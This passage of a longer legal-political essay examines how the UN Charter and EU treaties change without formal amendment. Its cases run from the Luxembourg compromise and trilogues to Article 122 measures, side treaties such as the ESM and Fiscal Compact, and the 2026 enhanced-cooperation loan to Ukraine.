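How far a change departs from the Charter's text doesn't explain whether it succeeded. Self-defence against armed groups is more disputed than abstention, even though it fits Article 51 better than abstention fits "concurring votes". Russia needed only a letter from Yeltsin to take the Soviet Union's seat, although Article 23 lists the Soviet Union by name. Objections don't explain success either, since Uniting for Peace and the decisions on Korea prevailed despite protests from a permanent member.

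In each successful change, an organ could put the new reading into effect by itself. The Council's president declared a resolution adopted despite an abstention, the Assembly seated the delegates from Beijing, and a force deployed once its host agreed. Objectors could protest, but their consent was not needed. No organ can do the same for self-defence. Each government judges its own case first, and the Security Council is unlikely to rule on the doctrine while permanent members that rely on it can veto the ruling. Ending the veto would require a president of the Council to declare a resolution adopted despite a permanent member's vote against it, and the other members to obey the resolution.

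Most of the changes were also easier to make because they left the permanent members with their veto. A permanent member that could no longer block a resolution by abstaining could still vote against it, and Uniting for Peace produced only recommendations. The exception was the government in Taipei, which lost China's seat and the veto that came with it in 1971. The General Assembly made that decision, and Taipei had only one vote there and no veto.

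The General Assembly sent peacekeepers to Egypt without Soviet help, but it could not make the Soviet Union pay its share of the cost, even after the International Court of Justice issued an opinion supporting the Assembly.

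## How the EU treaties have changed between amendments

Unlike the UN, the EU has a court with the last word on its treaties, but much of its informal change has come from governments, the European Parliament and the European Central Bank, often without a lawsuit. In the most famous early case, governments brought back a veto that the treaties had removed, whereas abstention in the UN Security Council weakened a veto that the UN Charter provided.

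### The Luxembourg compromise

The 1957 treaty founding the European Economic Community required unanimity on many subjects, but only for a transitional period. The six governments were due to start deciding several of these subjects, including farm policy, by qualified majority in January 1966. In July 1965 France stopped attending Council meetings. The immediate dispute was over how to pay for the common farm policy, but President Charles de Gaulle also objected that France could be outvoted.

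France returned after the six governments agreed on a short statement in Luxembourg on 29 January 1966. They agreed that when a majority could decide but a member's "very important interests" were at stake, all six would try to find, within a reasonable time, a solution everyone could accept. France added that in such cases discussion must continue until they agreed unanimously. The other five did not accept this, and the statement recorded that the six differed over what to do if they failed to agree.

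Because the governments had only agreed to disagree, the treaty's voting rule did not change. But for most of the next two decades, ministers acted much as if France had won the argument. They kept negotiating until nobody objected, even on minor matters where no government claimed a vital interest. Ministers had little reason to outvote a colleague when they might soon want the same protection themselves.

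The protection was never complete. In May 1982 the United Kingdom tried to hold up an increase in farm prices to get a better deal on its budget contribution. The majority concluded that Britain's real interest lay in the budget, and voted the increase through. Denmark and Greece joined the United Kingdom in refusing to vote, but the three held only 18 of the Council's 63 votes, one short of a blocking minority. In 1985 West Germany claimed a vital interest and stopped the Council from cutting cereal prices, although the Commission then made much of the cut under its own powers.

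The Single European Act moved much single-market law to majority voting in 1987. That year the Council also changed its rules of procedure so that a simple majority of its members could demand a vote. Governments have rarely invoked the Luxembourg compromise since, though they still adopt most laws without a recorded vote against. The 1997 Amsterdam Treaty adopted part of the French position by letting a member stop a majority vote on foreign policy for "important and stated reasons of national policy", and a similar clause is still in force.

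### Negotiating laws in threes

Other practices fill gaps in the text. Article 294 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) describes in detail how the European Parliament and the Council pass most laws. A proposal can have up to three readings. If Parliament and the Council still disagree after the second, a conciliation committee with equal numbers from each side looks for a compromise.

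In practice, small teams from the Parliament and the Council meet in private with Commission officials, usually before the first reading is over. Once the teams reach a deal, the two institutions formally adopt it. Article 294 does not mention these meetings, called trilogues. In the 2014–2019 parliamentary term, about nine in ten laws passed at first reading and none went to conciliation.

Lawyers disagree about how much of a change trilogues are. Bruno de Witte, a specialist in EU constitutional law, says they complement the treaty, because every formal step still takes place and no phrase in Article 294 has acquired a new meaning. Gardiner (2026), in *Unknown, Unchecked, Unchallenged*, puts them closer to constitutional change. The Parliament's rules set out who negotiates and how, and nothing in the treaties provides for this. An agreement between the institutions covers part of it, but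 the Parliament alone invented the "shadow rapporteur", a member who follows a bill for a party group other than the one in charge of it. Shadow rapporteurs make the full Parliament more likely to accept the deal.

De Witte's description fits the legal position better, since either institution could insist on all three readings without breaking a rule. But trilogues have moved a great deal of influence from the full chamber, which debates in public, to a few negotiators who meet in private.

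### What the Parliament gave itself

Article 232 TFEU lets the Parliament adopt its own rules of procedure by a majority of its members. No government has to agree, and the Parliament has used these rules to gain powers that the treaties did not give it.

Until 1979 the governments alone appointed the Commission. That year, when voters first elected the Parliament directly, the Parliament changed its rules to provide for a debate and vote on each incoming Commission. The governments did not have to take any notice, but they recognized the practice in a declaration at Stuttgart in 1983 and agreed to consult the leaders of the Parliament's party groups on the choice of president. From 1993 new Commissions waited for the vote before being sworn in, and the Maastricht Treaty made the vote a legal requirement.

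The Parliament then added a committee hearing for each nominee to the Commission, a step the treaties still don't mention. Jacques Santer's incoming Commission agreed to attend hearings in 1994, although it didn't have to. In 2004 José Manuel Barroso withdrew his whole team after the hearing of the Italian nominee, Rocco Buttiglione, made it likely that the Parliament would reject them. The hearings have no legal force, but the Parliament can reject the entire Commission, so nominees can't easily refuse to attend.

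The practice for choosing the Commission president is not fully settled. Under the Lisbon Treaty, the European Council proposes a candidate, "taking into account" the European elections, and the Parliament then elects or rejects that person. Before the 2014 election, the main parties each named a lead candidate, and the Parliament's leaders insisted that the president must be one of them. The European Council nominated Jean-Claude Juncker, the lead candidate of the largest party, over British and Hungarian objections. In 2019 it passed over all the lead candidates and chose Ursula von der Leyen, whom the Parliament elected with nine more votes than she needed. She was the largest party's lead candidate in 2024, and the European Council nominated her again.

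Gardiner considers the lead-candidate convention "relatively settled" and suggests that even 2019 may fit it, depending on how the convention is worded. That seems generous, since national leaders ignored the lead candidates that year and the Parliament gave way. The 2024 appointment was an easy test because the winning party's candidate was already in office.

The Parliament first gained its veto over the budget by reinterpreting a treaty clause. A 1970 treaty gave it the last word on "non-compulsory" spending, only about 4% of the total, and left the rest to the Council. The treaty also provided that the Parliament's president "shall declare that the budget has been adopted". The Parliament changed its rules so that its president would declare this only after a vote on the whole budget, which let it block all of the spending. This went against what the governments had agreed when they negotiated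 the treaty, but the Council respected the vote. Removing the clause required a unanimous amendment, which the governments could not agree on, so the Parliament's interpretation stood until a later amendment wrote its power into the text.

Gardiner emphasizes that changes of this kind depend on the other institutions accepting them. The Council must "consult" the Parliament before it appoints members of the Court of Auditors, which checks the EU's accounts. The Parliament questions the nominees, votes on them and asks the Council to withdraw any it rejects. The Council usually does, but has sometimes appointed them anyway. "Consult" here now means something close to "obtain approval from", though the Council still has the right to insist on the older meaning.

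### Stretching a legal basis

The EU may act only where the treaties give it the power, so every EU law must be based on a treaty article, called its legal basis. That article determines whether the Council decides unanimously or by majority and whether the Parliament has a say, so choosing an article often means choosing a voting rule. The institutions stretch a legal basis when they use it for something its drafters probably did not have in mind.

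#### Bond-buying in 2012

In July 2012 the interest rate on Spain's ten-year debt passed 7%, as investors feared that some countries would leave the euro. On 6 September the European Central Bank (ECB) announced that it was ready to buy the bonds of governments in difficulty, with no limit set in advance, if they had accepted the conditions of a rescue programme.

The ECB relied on Article 127 TFEU, under which it runs monetary policy mainly to keep prices stable, and on Article 18 of its statute, which lets it trade in securities. These provisions seemed meant for routine operations, in which a central bank buys and sells assets to steer interest rates for the whole currency area. Under the new plan, the ECB would use them to lower the borrowing costs of particular governments.

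The ECB argued that fear of a break-up of the euro had cut the link between its own interest rate and the rates that households and firms paid in countries such as Spain, and that restoring this link was monetary policy. It also argued that the plan respected Article 123, which forbids the ECB to buy bonds directly from governments, because it would buy only from investors who already held them. Jens Weidmann, the head of Germany's central bank, thought that this still came too close to printing money for governments. The EU's court upheld the plan in 2015. By then borrowing costs had fallen sharply, and the ECB never bought any bonds under the plan.

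#### Joint borrowing in 2020

Article 122 TFEU lets the Council adopt measures "appropriate to the economic situation", in particular when supplies of products such as energy run short. It also lets the Council give financial help to a member state in severe difficulty because of a natural disaster or another exceptional event. The Council decides by qualified majority, and the Parliament has no vote. The wording seems intended for emergencies such as an oil shock or an earthquake.

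In 2020 the Council used Article 122 to set up a pandemic recovery fund of €750 billion at 2018 prices, including €390 billion in grants. The EU had borrowed before, chiefly to lend to governments, but it had never borrowed on anything like this scale to fund grants. Article 310 requires the EU budget to balance, and Article 311 requires the EU to finance it "wholly from own resources", meaning revenue that belongs to the EU by right, such as customs duties and national contributions. The Council's lawyers reasoned that the borrowed money was earmarked revenue outside the ordinary budget, and that future contributions from the members guaranteed its repayment.

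The scheme still required unanimity, because the permission to borrow was in a separate decision under Article 311, which all 27 governments had to adopt and all 27 states had to ratify. That is nearly as much consent as a treaty amendment needs, although the permission was only temporary. Unanimity matters again now that the debt has to be serviced, because every government must accept the 2028 to 2034 budget, which has to cover the payments. Interfax-Ukraine's *24 країни ЄС підтримали пропозицію щодо додаткового кредиту Україні на EUR45 млрд* reported that EU leaders failed to agree on that budget in late November 2026.

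#### Russian assets in 2025

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the EU froze about €210 billion belonging to Russia's central bank, most of it at Euroclear, a securities depository in Belgium. The freeze was part of the EU's sanctions, which require a unanimous foreign policy decision before the Council can cut financial ties with a country under Article 215 TFEU. Governments had to renew the sanctions every six months, so one refusal could have released the money, and Hungary had repeatedly threatened to refuse.

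On 12 December 2025 the Council used Article 122 to ban any transfer of the assets back to Russia for as long as the economic danger lasted. Hungary and Slovakia voted against, but a qualified majority was enough. The Council argued that returning the money would help Russia continue the war and so cause serious economic difficulties in the EU. It presented the ban as protection for the European economy, separate from the sanctions.

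The obvious objection is that the treaties already have a provision for cutting financial ties with another country, and it requires a unanimous decision first. If Article 122 also covers such cases, a majority can avoid that requirement whenever a foreign policy problem has large economic effects, as most serious ones do. The Council can answer that two articles may overlap and that the economic risk was real. But the most important change was in the voting rule, since the assets and the state that owned them were the same as before.

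Hungarian voters removed Viktor Orbán from office four months later. By June, the EU was preparing to extend its sanctions against Russia for twelve months instead of the usual six, according to The Brussels Times' *António Costa is emerging as the EU's representative to talk with Putin*. The use of Article 122, which Orbán's government had prompted, remained a precedent.

#### Whose consent became unnecessary

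The ECB's plan did not require a vote by governments. The joint borrowing needed the consent of all of them, as did the creation of a common bank supervisor in 2013. Article 127(6) TFEU lets the Council give the ECB "specific tasks" in supervising banks, and the Council used it to give the ECB far broader supervisory powers than that phrase suggests. When all the governments agree, stretching a legal basis mainly lets them avoid a convention, national ratifications and possible referendums. The Russian assets decision went further because it overrode two governments that had previously had a veto.

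### Variation or mutation

By the mid-2010s many lawyers believed that the measures taken during the euro crisis had changed the EU's constitution. Agustín Menéndez called it a "platitude" to say that the crises had brought fundamental change, and Kaarlo and Klaus Tuori wrote of a "constitutional mutation". De Witte accepted that the law of the monetary union had been through a metamorphosis, but thought the EU's overall constitution was much as the Lisbon Treaty had left it.

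He answered in part that many critics were really alleging breaches of the treaties, for example of the rule against bailing out a member state. A mutation requires the main constitutional actors, such as governments, parliaments and the highest courts, to accept that a new rule has replaced the old one.

Some supporters of the mutation thesis held that power had moved to the European Council, which drew up detailed plans, a task the treaties leave to the Commission. De Witte replied that the main lasting reforms went through the ordinary legislative procedure, and that the Commission and the ECB gained power too. He also thought that leading the EU through a crisis was already the European Council's role under the treaties.

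Federico Fabbrini argued that the crisis had undermined equality between states, because large, rich states dominated and because votes in the European Stability Mechanism, the euro area's rescue fund, depend on how much each state pays in. De Witte answered that this confused political influence with legal voting rights, which had not changed inside the EU. He also did not think that EU law had been uniform before the crisis, because monetary union, foreign policy and policing had each had their own institutional rules since Maastricht.

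The mutation thesis is most plausible for the countries that received rescue loans. Their lenders set detailed conditions on pensions and health care, where the EU has no power to legislate. The only hint of such conditions in the treaties is the phrase "strict conditionality". De Witte conceded that the conditions greatly restricted those countries' control of their budgets, but he concluded that the crisis had increased the "institutional variation" between monetary union and the rest of EU law without altering the rest.

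De Witte's conclusion depends on the new practices staying inside monetary union, and he saw little evidence that they were spreading. There is more evidence now. The Council used Article 122 for an emergency loan fund in 2010, and has since used it for the recovery grants, for energy measures in 2022, for €150 billion of defence loans in 2025 and to ban the return of the Russian assets. "Variation" is therefore a less convincing description of how Article 122 is used than it was of the euro-crisis laws. But a mutation in de Witte's sense needs acceptance, which is still incomplete. The Parliament went to court over the defence loans because Article 122 had left it without a vote, and Hungary and Slovakia voted against the ban on returning the assets.

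### The castle method

On 12 February 2026 the EU's leaders met at Alden Biesen, a castle in Belgium, to discuss competitiveness. In *The Castle Method* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), the law professor Alberto Alemanno argues that they used the retreat to try to make treaty-level changes through a summit declaration.

Their joint statement favoured regulations, which apply directly in every member state, over directives, which each state turns into its own law. It called for systematic expiry dates in legislation and less use of delegated acts, the detailed rules that the Commission adopts under a law. It also endorsed more "omnibus" packages, which amend many laws at once, and a crackdown on governments that add their own requirements when they apply EU law. Von der Leyen promised to report to the European Council every year on progress with simplification.

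Alemanno's legal case rests mainly on two articles of the Treaty on European Union. Article 15 bars the European Council from exercising legislative functions, and he argues that prescribing the form and duration of laws is such a function. Article 17 makes the Commission responsible to the Parliament, so he sees the annual report as the start of a supervisory relationship that the drafters deliberately avoided. He adds that the Commission skipped consultations and impact assessments for its first ten omnibus packages. After the EU Ombudsman criticized these omissions, the Commission proposed new guidelines that would permit them.

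He contrasts the retreat with the Single European Act of 1986, when governments equally worried about competitiveness amended the treaties. He also calls the castle method a form of "constitutional drift". The term fits the gradual growth of the European Council's influence better than it fits Alden Biesen, where the leaders endorsed all of these reforms together in a published statement.

In a comment beneath the article, a reader who signed as "Just Someone" accepts that the method is "legally imperfect" but argues that waiting for unanimous ratification means paralysis, which feeds the populist movements that want to weaken the EU. The reader adds that Orbán used procedural protections as weapons, so strict procedure does not reliably protect democracy. This is a serious argument about some EU vetoes, but it has less force here because the Council already passes most single-market laws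 by qualified majority. Hungary's veto was therefore not the obstacle to simpler ones.

A better reply is that the statement has not changed anyone's legal powers. Article 15 also requires the European Council to set the EU's "general political directions and priorities", and a preference for simpler laws can reasonably count as one. The Commission may still propose a directive, and the Parliament and the Council may still amend or reject whatever it proposes. The Parliament can still dismiss the Commission, whatever it reports to the leaders.

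This reply is convincing on the choice between regulations and directives, because the treaties generally leave that choice open. It does not answer the complaint about consultation, because the treaties require the Commission to consult widely and its own guidelines can't override that duty. If the Commission stopped proposing directives even where they suited the subject better, Alemanno would have much stronger evidence that the leaders were directing legislation.

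### The Dublin team

At a summit in Dublin on 13 November 2026, the leaders agreed on a joint team to represent Europe if Russia allowed it into the American-mediated talks on ending the war in Ukraine. According to The Brussels Times' *Europe picks its team for peace talks on Ukraine*, the team would consist of France, Germany, Italy, Poland and the United Kingdom, with representatives of the Commission and the European Council. Euronews' *EU brings Italy and Poland into peace talks* (2026) also lists NATO. The team included the United Kingdom, which is no longer an EU member, but not Kaja Kallas, the EU's High Representative for foreign affairs.

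Kallas had cited the treaties to claim a role. Article 27 of the Treaty on European Union provides that the High Representative "shall represent the Union" in foreign and security policy and conduct political dialogue with others on its behalf. António Costa, the president of the European Council, answered that he represents the EU in this field at the level of heads of state or government, while the president of the Commission represents it on matters within its other powers. Von der Leyen said more bluntly, "We decide who represents us," as quoted in Fakti.bg's *Costa and von der Leyen reject Kallas as negotiator with Russia*.

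Costa's answer is based on Article 15, which has him represent the EU externally "at his level", but "without prejudice to the powers of the High Representative". The talks were not at his level either, since national security advisers would represent the five countries, according to UA.News' *Kallas excluded from EU negotiating team*, which cites Politico. Some diplomats defended Kallas's absence by pointing out that these advisers report directly to their leaders, and that the American and Russian foreign ministers had also missed the latest rounds. Those are practical reasons for the format, but they do not explain why Article 27 would not apply.

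Small groups of large states have negotiated for Europe before. In 2003 France, Germany and the United Kingdom opened talks with Iran on its nuclear programme, but the High Representative later joined them. If leaders kept leaving the High Representative out of such talks and the other governments accepted it, Article 27 could come to mean that the High Representative speaks for the EU only when leaders choose nobody else.

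It is too early to say that this has happened. In its own summary, the European Council called the line-up a proposal, according to EconoTimes' *Costa Says EU Leaders Agreed on Ukraine Talks Team in Dublin* (2026), and the Spanish and Lithuanian foreign ministers criticized how the leaders had formed the team. On 16 November Kallas told reporters to read in the treaties who was responsible for foreign policy and security, HuffPost Greece reported, though she acknowledged that the leaders could decide otherwise. She was also working with the foreign ministers on the demands the team would take to the talks. The team had not yet held its first round when von der Leyen addressed the Parliament on 25 November, according to Report's *Von der Leyen* (2026).

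## Side agreements that go round the amendment rule

Leaders at a summit can choose a negotiating team without ratification, but a binding limit on budget deficits or a fund of hundreds of billions of euros needs a firmer legal basis. If the members of a charter can't agree to amend it, those in favour can write a separate treaty and decide how many ratifications it needs to take effect.

### Setting a lower threshold

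A treaty binds only the states that accept it, so its drafters can choose which states to invite and can let it take effect before all of those states have ratified it. Article 48 of the Treaty on European Union allows neither for amendments to the EU treaties.

Twenty-five of the EU's 27 members signed the *Treaty on Stability, Coordination and Governance in the Economic and Monetary Union*, usually called the Fiscal Compact, in March 2012. It commits euro states to keep their budgets close to balance. The treaty could take effect once any twelve of the seventeen signatories that used the euro had ratified it.

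If each of the 17 euro states independently has an 80% chance of ratifying, the chance that exactly k ratify is C(17, k) × 0.8ᵏ × 0.2¹⁷⁻ᵏ, where C(17, k) is the number of ways to pick k states out of 17.

| States that ratify | Probability |
|---|---|
| 12 | 13.6% |
| 13 | 20.9% |
| 14 | 23.9% |
| 15 | 19.1% |
| 16 | 9.6% |
| All 17 | 2.3% |
| At least 12 | 89.4% |

This treaty would fail about 98% of the time under a unanimity rule, compared with about 11% under the threshold of twelve. To have the same 89% chance of entering into force under unanimity, it would need each state to be 99.3% likely to ratify.

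The states' decisions are not really independent of one another, and the threshold also affects them. A parliament that knows the treaty will take effect without its country is deciding only whether to join, because it cannot stop the other states from going ahead.

### What a holdout can charge

Being able to go ahead without a state also reduces the payment it can demand for its consent. Suppose ten states are negotiating an agreement worth 10 to each of them, and one wants a payment for agreeing. If the agreement needs all ten, the other nine would lose 90 by refusing, so they might pay up to 90. But if the nine can sign a smaller agreement worth 8 to each of them, they can get 72 without the tenth. Its consent adds only 18, so they won't pay more than 18.

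The price they settle on depends on how they bargain. A common assumption is that the two sides split equally what they gain by agreeing rather than letting the talks fail. Under unanimity, both would have nothing if the talks failed, so they split 100 and the holdout ends up with 50. The agreement itself is worth 10 to the holdout, so the nine pay it 40. If the nine can go ahead without the holdout, agreeing adds only 28, so the holdout gets 14 and the payment falls to 4.

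The holdout's position outside the agreement matters too. It may enjoy some of the benefits without joining, or the others' agreement may harm it.

| If the talks fail | Total for the nine | Holdout's result | Payment for its consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| The nine go ahead | 72 | 0 | 4 |
| The nine go ahead and the holdout benefits too | 72 | 8 | 8 |
| The nine go ahead and the holdout suffers | 72 | −12 | −2 |

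In the last row the payment is negative, which means that the holdout pays to get in.

In *Defragmenting the Single Market through ‘Enhanced Cooperation’*, Philippart, an expert at the European Commission, makes a similar distinction between "club goods", which only participants enjoy, and "public goods", from which nobody can exclude outsiders. Outsiders have a strong reason to join a club but little reason to contribute to a public good. Philippart adds that the prospect of a smaller group going ahead has sometimes led reluctant governments to agree. He cites the European arrest warrant of 2002 and a 2003 directive on energy taxes.

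### Schengen

In the early 1980s the members of the European Community could not agree to abolish passport checks at their shared borders. The United Kingdom in particular wanted to keep them. On 14 June 1985 Belgium, France, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany signed their own agreement near the Luxembourg village of Schengen to phase out the checks between them. A 1990 convention set out what would replace the checks, including common visa rules, police cooperation and a shared database of wanted people and stolen goods. The checks between the original five countries, Spain and Portugal ended in March 1995.

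All five states that signed the 1985 Schengen agreement had to ratify it, but only governments that already wanted open borders negotiated it. Others joined later, one at a time, and by the end of 1996 thirteen of the EU's fifteen members had signed.

The Amsterdam Treaty brought the Schengen rules into EU law in 1999 through a protocol. All fifteen members had to ratify it, including the United Kingdom and Ireland, which agreed because the protocol let them stay out. The amendment had been impossible in 1985 but was fairly easy after 14 years of work outside the treaties, because the other thirteen members were no longer asking these two to give up anything.

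Before their rules became part of the EU treaties, the Schengen states ran their system through an Executive Committee of ministers, which adopted many decisions. The EU's Council took over the committee's role and had to settle which of those decisions still mattered and which treaty article each belonged under. Countries that have joined the EU since then have had to accept the Schengen rules in full, including those that a few governments wrote before 1999.

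### The European Stability Mechanism

In 2010 Greece could no longer get affordable loans, and the EU's budget was far too small to rescue a government. The euro states first set up a temporary fund. In February 2012 all 17 signed a treaty creating a permanent one, the European Stability Mechanism (ESM), which could lend up to €500 billion.

The ESM treaty needed ratification by states holding 90% of the fund's capital. Germany held about 27%, France 20%, Italy 18% and Spain 12%, so any of these four could block it alone. None of the other 13 states, which together held less than 23%, could do so. Germany's constitutional court allowed German ratification in September 2012, and the treaty took effect on the 27th, while Estonia was still completing its own procedure.

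A threshold that gives some states a veto can cause long delays. The treaty creating the EU's Unified Patent Court needed 13 ratifications, including those of the three states with the most patents. Of those three, Britain left the EU, and a constitutional challenge held up ratification in Germany. Philippart notes that collecting the ratifications took ten years.

With this fund in mind, EU leaders used the simplified procedure in 2011 to add a paragraph to Article 136 TFEU stating that the euro states may set up a stability mechanism. But all 27 members had to approve the amendment, and the Irish Treaty Series' *European Council Decision amending Article 136* (2014) gives its date of entry into force as 1 May 2013. By then the fund had been running for seven months and had lent money to Spain.

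Thomas Pringle, an independent member of the Irish parliament, argued in the Irish courts that the states had no right to create the fund, at least until the amendment took effect. He also relied on Article 125 TFEU, the "no-bailout" clause, which says no member state may be liable for another's commitments or take them over. Ireland's Supreme Court referred the questions to the EU's court. In November 2012, all of that court's judges sat in *Thomas Pringle v Government of Ireland* and ruled against him on every point.

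The Court held that the simplified procedure was lawful because the new paragraph gave the EU no new powers. It also held that the states did not have to wait for the amendment, because it only confirmed a power they already had. The one amendment governments managed to make was therefore not legally necessary. The German government had wanted it mainly as protection against a challenge in its constitutional court.

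On the no-bailout clause, the Court reasoned that a loan does not take over anybody's debts. The borrowing government still owes its old creditors in full, and now owes the fund as well. This fits the wording of Article 125 well. The Court added that the clause exists to keep governments under market pressure to budget soundly, and that strict loan conditions preserve this pressure. That is less convincing, since investors who expect a rescue will probably lend more cheaply even to a careless government.

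After going round one unanimity rule, the euro states created another by requiring every ESM member to ratify changes to the ESM treaty. In 2021 they signed changes that would let the ESM support the EU's fund for winding up failed banks. Every other member had ratified these changes when the lower house of Italy's parliament voted them down in December 2023.

### The Fiscal Compact

Germany and France wanted stricter budget rules in the EU treaties themselves. At a summit on the night of 8 December 2011, the British Prime Minister, David Cameron, asked for a protocol protecting Britain's financial industry in return for his consent. The others refused, and he vetoed the amendment. His demand relied on the others needing his consent, but they could sign a separate treaty without him and did so within three months. He got no protocol. The Czech government also stayed out at first.

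In *The Stability Treaty* (2012), Peers counts eight ratifications by mid-September 2012, five of them by euro states. Finland became the twelfth euro state to ratify on 21 December, and the Compact took effect on 1 January 2013. Belgium, Luxembourg, Malta, the Netherlands and Slovakia had not yet finished ratifying. Belgium did not ratify until 2014, so a unanimity rule would have delayed the Compact by more than a year even though nobody refused.

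Ireland held a referendum on the Compact in May 2012. A no vote would only have kept Ireland out, whereas a no to an EU treaty amendment would have blocked it for every member state, as the first Irish vote on the Lisbon Treaty did in 2008. But Ireland would also have lost access to new ESM loans, because the two treaties made those loans conditional on ratifying the Compact from March 2013. Ireland depended on rescue loans at the time. About 60% voted yes, but the result does not show how many of them supported the budget rules and how many were afraid of losing access to the loans.

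The Compact applies only as far as it is compatible with EU law, so its parties could not use it to rewrite the EU's voting rules, but they came close. Under Article 126 TFEU, the Council needs a qualified majority to find that a government's deficit is excessive. In Article 7 of the Compact, the euro states promised to support the Commission's proposals against a euro state with an excessive deficit unless a qualified majority of them was opposed. If they all keep this promise, a qualified majority is now needed to block a proposal rather than to pass it. The voting rule in the EU treaty is unchanged, but the states have agreed in advance how to vote under it.

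Triantafyllou (2023), in *Treaty revision*, observes that governments that make this kind of arrangement traditionally switch to the EU's normal methods later. Schengen fits this pattern better than the Compact does. The parties to the Compact gave themselves five years to take the steps needed to bring its substance into EU law. The Commission proposed a directive to do this in December 2017, weeks before the deadline, but the governments did not adopt it.

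### Agreements on what a treaty means

Governments can also use a side agreement to win over a holdout. In June 1992 Danish voters rejected the Maastricht Treaty by 50.7% to 49.3%. The other eleven governments did not want to renegotiate it, because any change would have meant starting ratification again. That December, at a summit in Edinburgh, all twelve governments adopted a decision that applied only to Denmark. It stated that EU citizenship would not replace national citizenship, and it recorded that Denmark would not adopt the single currency or take part in decisions with defence implications. In a second referendum in May 1993, 56.7% of Danish voters approved the treaty.

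The Edinburgh decision was binding in international law, but it needed no ratification because the governments presented it as compatible with the treaty. This was accurate on citizenship, and also on the currency, because a Maastricht protocol already let Denmark stay out. The defence exemption is harder to describe as an interpretation, because nothing in the treaty provided for it. The member states later put it into a protocol to the Amsterdam Treaty, and Denmark gave it up after a referendum in 2022.

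After Irish voters rejected the Lisbon Treaty in 2008, the other governments used the same method. In June 2009 the 27 leaders adopted a decision stating that the treaty did not affect Ireland's constitutional provisions on the right to life, the EU's powers over tax, or Irish military neutrality. They declared that the decision clarified the treaty without changing it, so states that had already ratified the treaty did not have to do so again. They also promised to keep one commissioner per country, which the treaty let them do by unanimous decision, without an amendment. Irish voters approved Lisbon that October with 67% of the vote, and a protocol containing the guarantees took effect in 2014.

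These agreements avoided national ratification, where most EU amendments have run into trouble, but they still needed every government's consent. The other members gave up little by agreeing, since no government had planned to impose an abortion law on Ireland or send Danish soldiers anywhere. The method can't help much when a holdout objects to something the treaty actually does. In February 2016 the EU's leaders adopted a similar decision for the United Kingdom, but it lapsed when British voters chose to leave the EU that June.

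### The seabed agreement of 1994

The largest change of this kind outside the EU concerns mining on the ocean floor. The 1982 Law of the Sea Convention created the International Seabed Authority to control mining beyond national waters. Part XI limited production and required mining companies to share technology with the Authority's own mining enterprise. The United States refused to sign because of these rules, and most other industrial countries did not ratify.

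By November 1993, sixty states had ratified the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, so it was due to take effect a year later. Nearly all of them were developing countries, and the countries most able to fund the International Seabed Authority or to mine the seabed had not joined. Amending Part XI, which governs seabed mining, required ratification by three quarters of the parties rather than all of them, but an amendment first had to be approved within the Authority, which did not yet exist.

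Governments instead negotiated a separate agreement "relating to the implementation of Part XI", which the UN General Assembly adopted in July 1994 by 121 votes to none, with seven abstentions. Despite its title, the agreement changes Part XI, providing that the production limits and the duty to share technology "shall not apply". Part XI and the agreement count as a single instrument, and the agreement prevails where they conflict.

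The drafters also made it easy to consent to the agreement. Any state that ratified the Convention from then on accepted the agreement as well. A state that had ratified earlier could sign the agreement and would be bound a year after its adoption unless it objected. States that had voted for the agreement applied it provisionally from November 1994 unless they opted out in writing. To enter into force permanently, the agreement needed the consent of 40 states, including at least seven that had invested early in seabed mining, of which at least five had to be developed countries. It entered into force in July 1996.

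The agreement changed the seabed regime but left the Convention's original text in place. Germany and the United Kingdom joined, though the United States still has not. Some states that ratified the Convention before 1994 have never formally accepted the agreement, but they take part in an Authority that works under it. They could claim to be bound only by the original Part XI, but no organ applies it.

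### Enhanced cooperation and the loan to Ukraine

The EU treaties themselves let a smaller group of members act through enhanced cooperation. At least nine members can use EU institutions and procedures to make law that binds only themselves, if the EU as a whole can't reach the goal within a reasonable period. The Commission must propose the cooperation and the European Parliament must consent before the Council authorizes it, usually by qualified majority. Other members can attend the discussions without voting, and can join later.

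Enhanced cooperation follows the treaties' own rules, so it isn't a side agreement. Nor is it an amendment, because the participants can't use it to change the treaties or give the EU new powers. If the subject normally requires unanimity, all the participants must agree, but other member states have no say. The participants can still fail to agree. Bottner (2022) counted five uses since the Amsterdam Treaty introduced enhanced cooperation, including a tax on financial transactions that eleven states got permission to create in 2013 but never managed to adopt.

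The most prominent use so far began in December 2025, when EU leaders agreed to lend Ukraine €90 billion. The EU would borrow the money on the markets and guarantee the debt with its budget. The Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia did not want to share the cost. The Council's *Decision authorising enhanced cooperation on the establishment of a Loan for Ukraine* (2026) records that on 19 December, only 16 days after the Commission had made its original proposals, the ambassadors of the other 24 countries concluded that the EU as a whole could not act within a reasonable period. The 24 asked for enhanced cooperation the next day. The decision justifies this speed by Ukraine's urgent need for money, but acting so fast greatly weakens the idea that enhanced cooperation is a last resort.

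In terms of the holdout game, the three got a public good without paying for it. They share in any gain in European security, while the other 24 will pay about €3 billion a year in interest. In exchange, the three were supposed to let the others go ahead.

One part of the plan still needed all 27 votes, because the guarantee exceeded the spending ceilings in the EU's multi-year budget and only a unanimous Council can change those. Vysotska and Protz (2026), in *Council of the EU approves two acts for €90bn Ukraine loan*, reported that on 24 February 2026 the Council adopted the loan itself and a related law, but Hungary blocked the budget change. Viktor Orbán had supported the loan in December and secured Hungary's exemption from it. He now wanted Ukraine to reopen the Druzhba pipeline, which carried Russian oil to Hungary and had been shut since a Russian strike on a pumping station in late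 January.

The pipeline reopened on 22 April, and the Council adopted the budget change the next day. OSW (2026), a Polish research centre, calls the resumption of oil transit the direct reason Hungary dropped its veto. Liboreiro (2026), in *EU approves €90 billion loan for Ukraine after Hungary lifts controversial veto*, gives more weight to Orbán's election defeat that month, which had encouraged the Council's presidency to put the loan back on the agenda before Ukraine announced the repair. Either way, Hungary had little bargaining power over the loan itself, which the 24 could adopt alone, but it could hold up everything by blocking the one budget law that needed its vote.

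In May, Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič argued against waiting for treaty change and cited the loan as an example of what governments could do without unanimity, according to Agence Europe. The example is awkward because the money waited two months for a unanimous vote. The ESM had avoided this problem because its members put up their own capital, so it didn't need room in the EU budget. Pala (2026) reported in *11 EU countries call for measures to overcome veto obstruction* that the eleven governments that called for limits on vetoes in September also asked their colleagues to stop blocking foreign policy decisions over "essentially unrelated" matters.

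### What side agreements cost

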